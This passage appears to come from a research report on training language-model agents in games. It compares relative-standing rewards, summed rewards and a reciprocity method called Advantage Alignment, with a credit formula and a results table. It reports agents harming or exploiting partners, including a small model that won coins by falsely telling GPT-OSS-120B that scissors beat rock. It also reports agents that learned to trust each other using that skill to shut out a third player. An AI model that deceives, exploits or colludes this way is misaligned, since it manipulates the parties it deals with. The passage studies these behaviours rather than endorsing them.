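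The third remedy is to reward relative standing less. Macé and colleagues suggest choosing models by absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. This would remove the reward for harm that only improves an agent's rank. But agents would still be rewarded for harm that brings in coins or apples. The greedy models in Trust-and-Split and the agents that fired at each other in Gathering were rewarded only for their own points. Developers who gave up zero-sum self-play would also lose an easy source of opponents that improve along with the learner.

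Rewarding agents for everyone's success can instead let others take advantage of them. The models trained on summed rewards ended up with 17.5 points against greedy partners. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that in earlier research, ethical constraints also encouraged cooperation but could leave models open to exploitation. Large general-purpose models are vulnerable too. A small model trained directly against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, began exploiting the larger model after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

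Macé and colleagues considered a related worry, that an AI system known to be free of spite would get worse deals. They expected the effect to be small, partly because other agents might not know how spiteful the system was. But a learner that can play repeatedly against the same model can find this out by trying.

Reciprocity offers a way out. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much credit an action gets in training. Leaving out the discounting, the credit is

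A + β × B × H

where A is how much better than average the action turned out for the agent, B is the same for its partner, and H adds up how well the agent has recently been doing. The number β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose β is 0.5 and an action loses the agent 1 point while bringing its partner 3. If the agent has been doing well (H = 2), the credit is −1 + 3 = 2, and training encourages the generous action. If it has been doing badly (H = −2), the credit is −1 − 3 = −4, and training discourages it.

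| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and cooperative | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Two reciprocal players | 41.6 | 41.6 |

A greedy player earns far less from a reciprocal partner than from a cooperative one. A new model trained against fixed reciprocal players learned to cooperate with them. In one example, a reciprocal player retaliated in round 7 but was cooperating again by round 9, after its partner had resumed cooperating. Researchers can measure whether an agent stops punishing once its partner cooperates again to distinguish an agent that punishes as a deterrent from one that likes punishing.

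The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight runs still ended in greed, all three attempts with a model from another family broke down, and reciprocal players took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. The games also had only two players. In Baker's Oasis, agents that had learned whom to trust used that skill to shut out a third, so the method still needs testing with a player outside the partnership.
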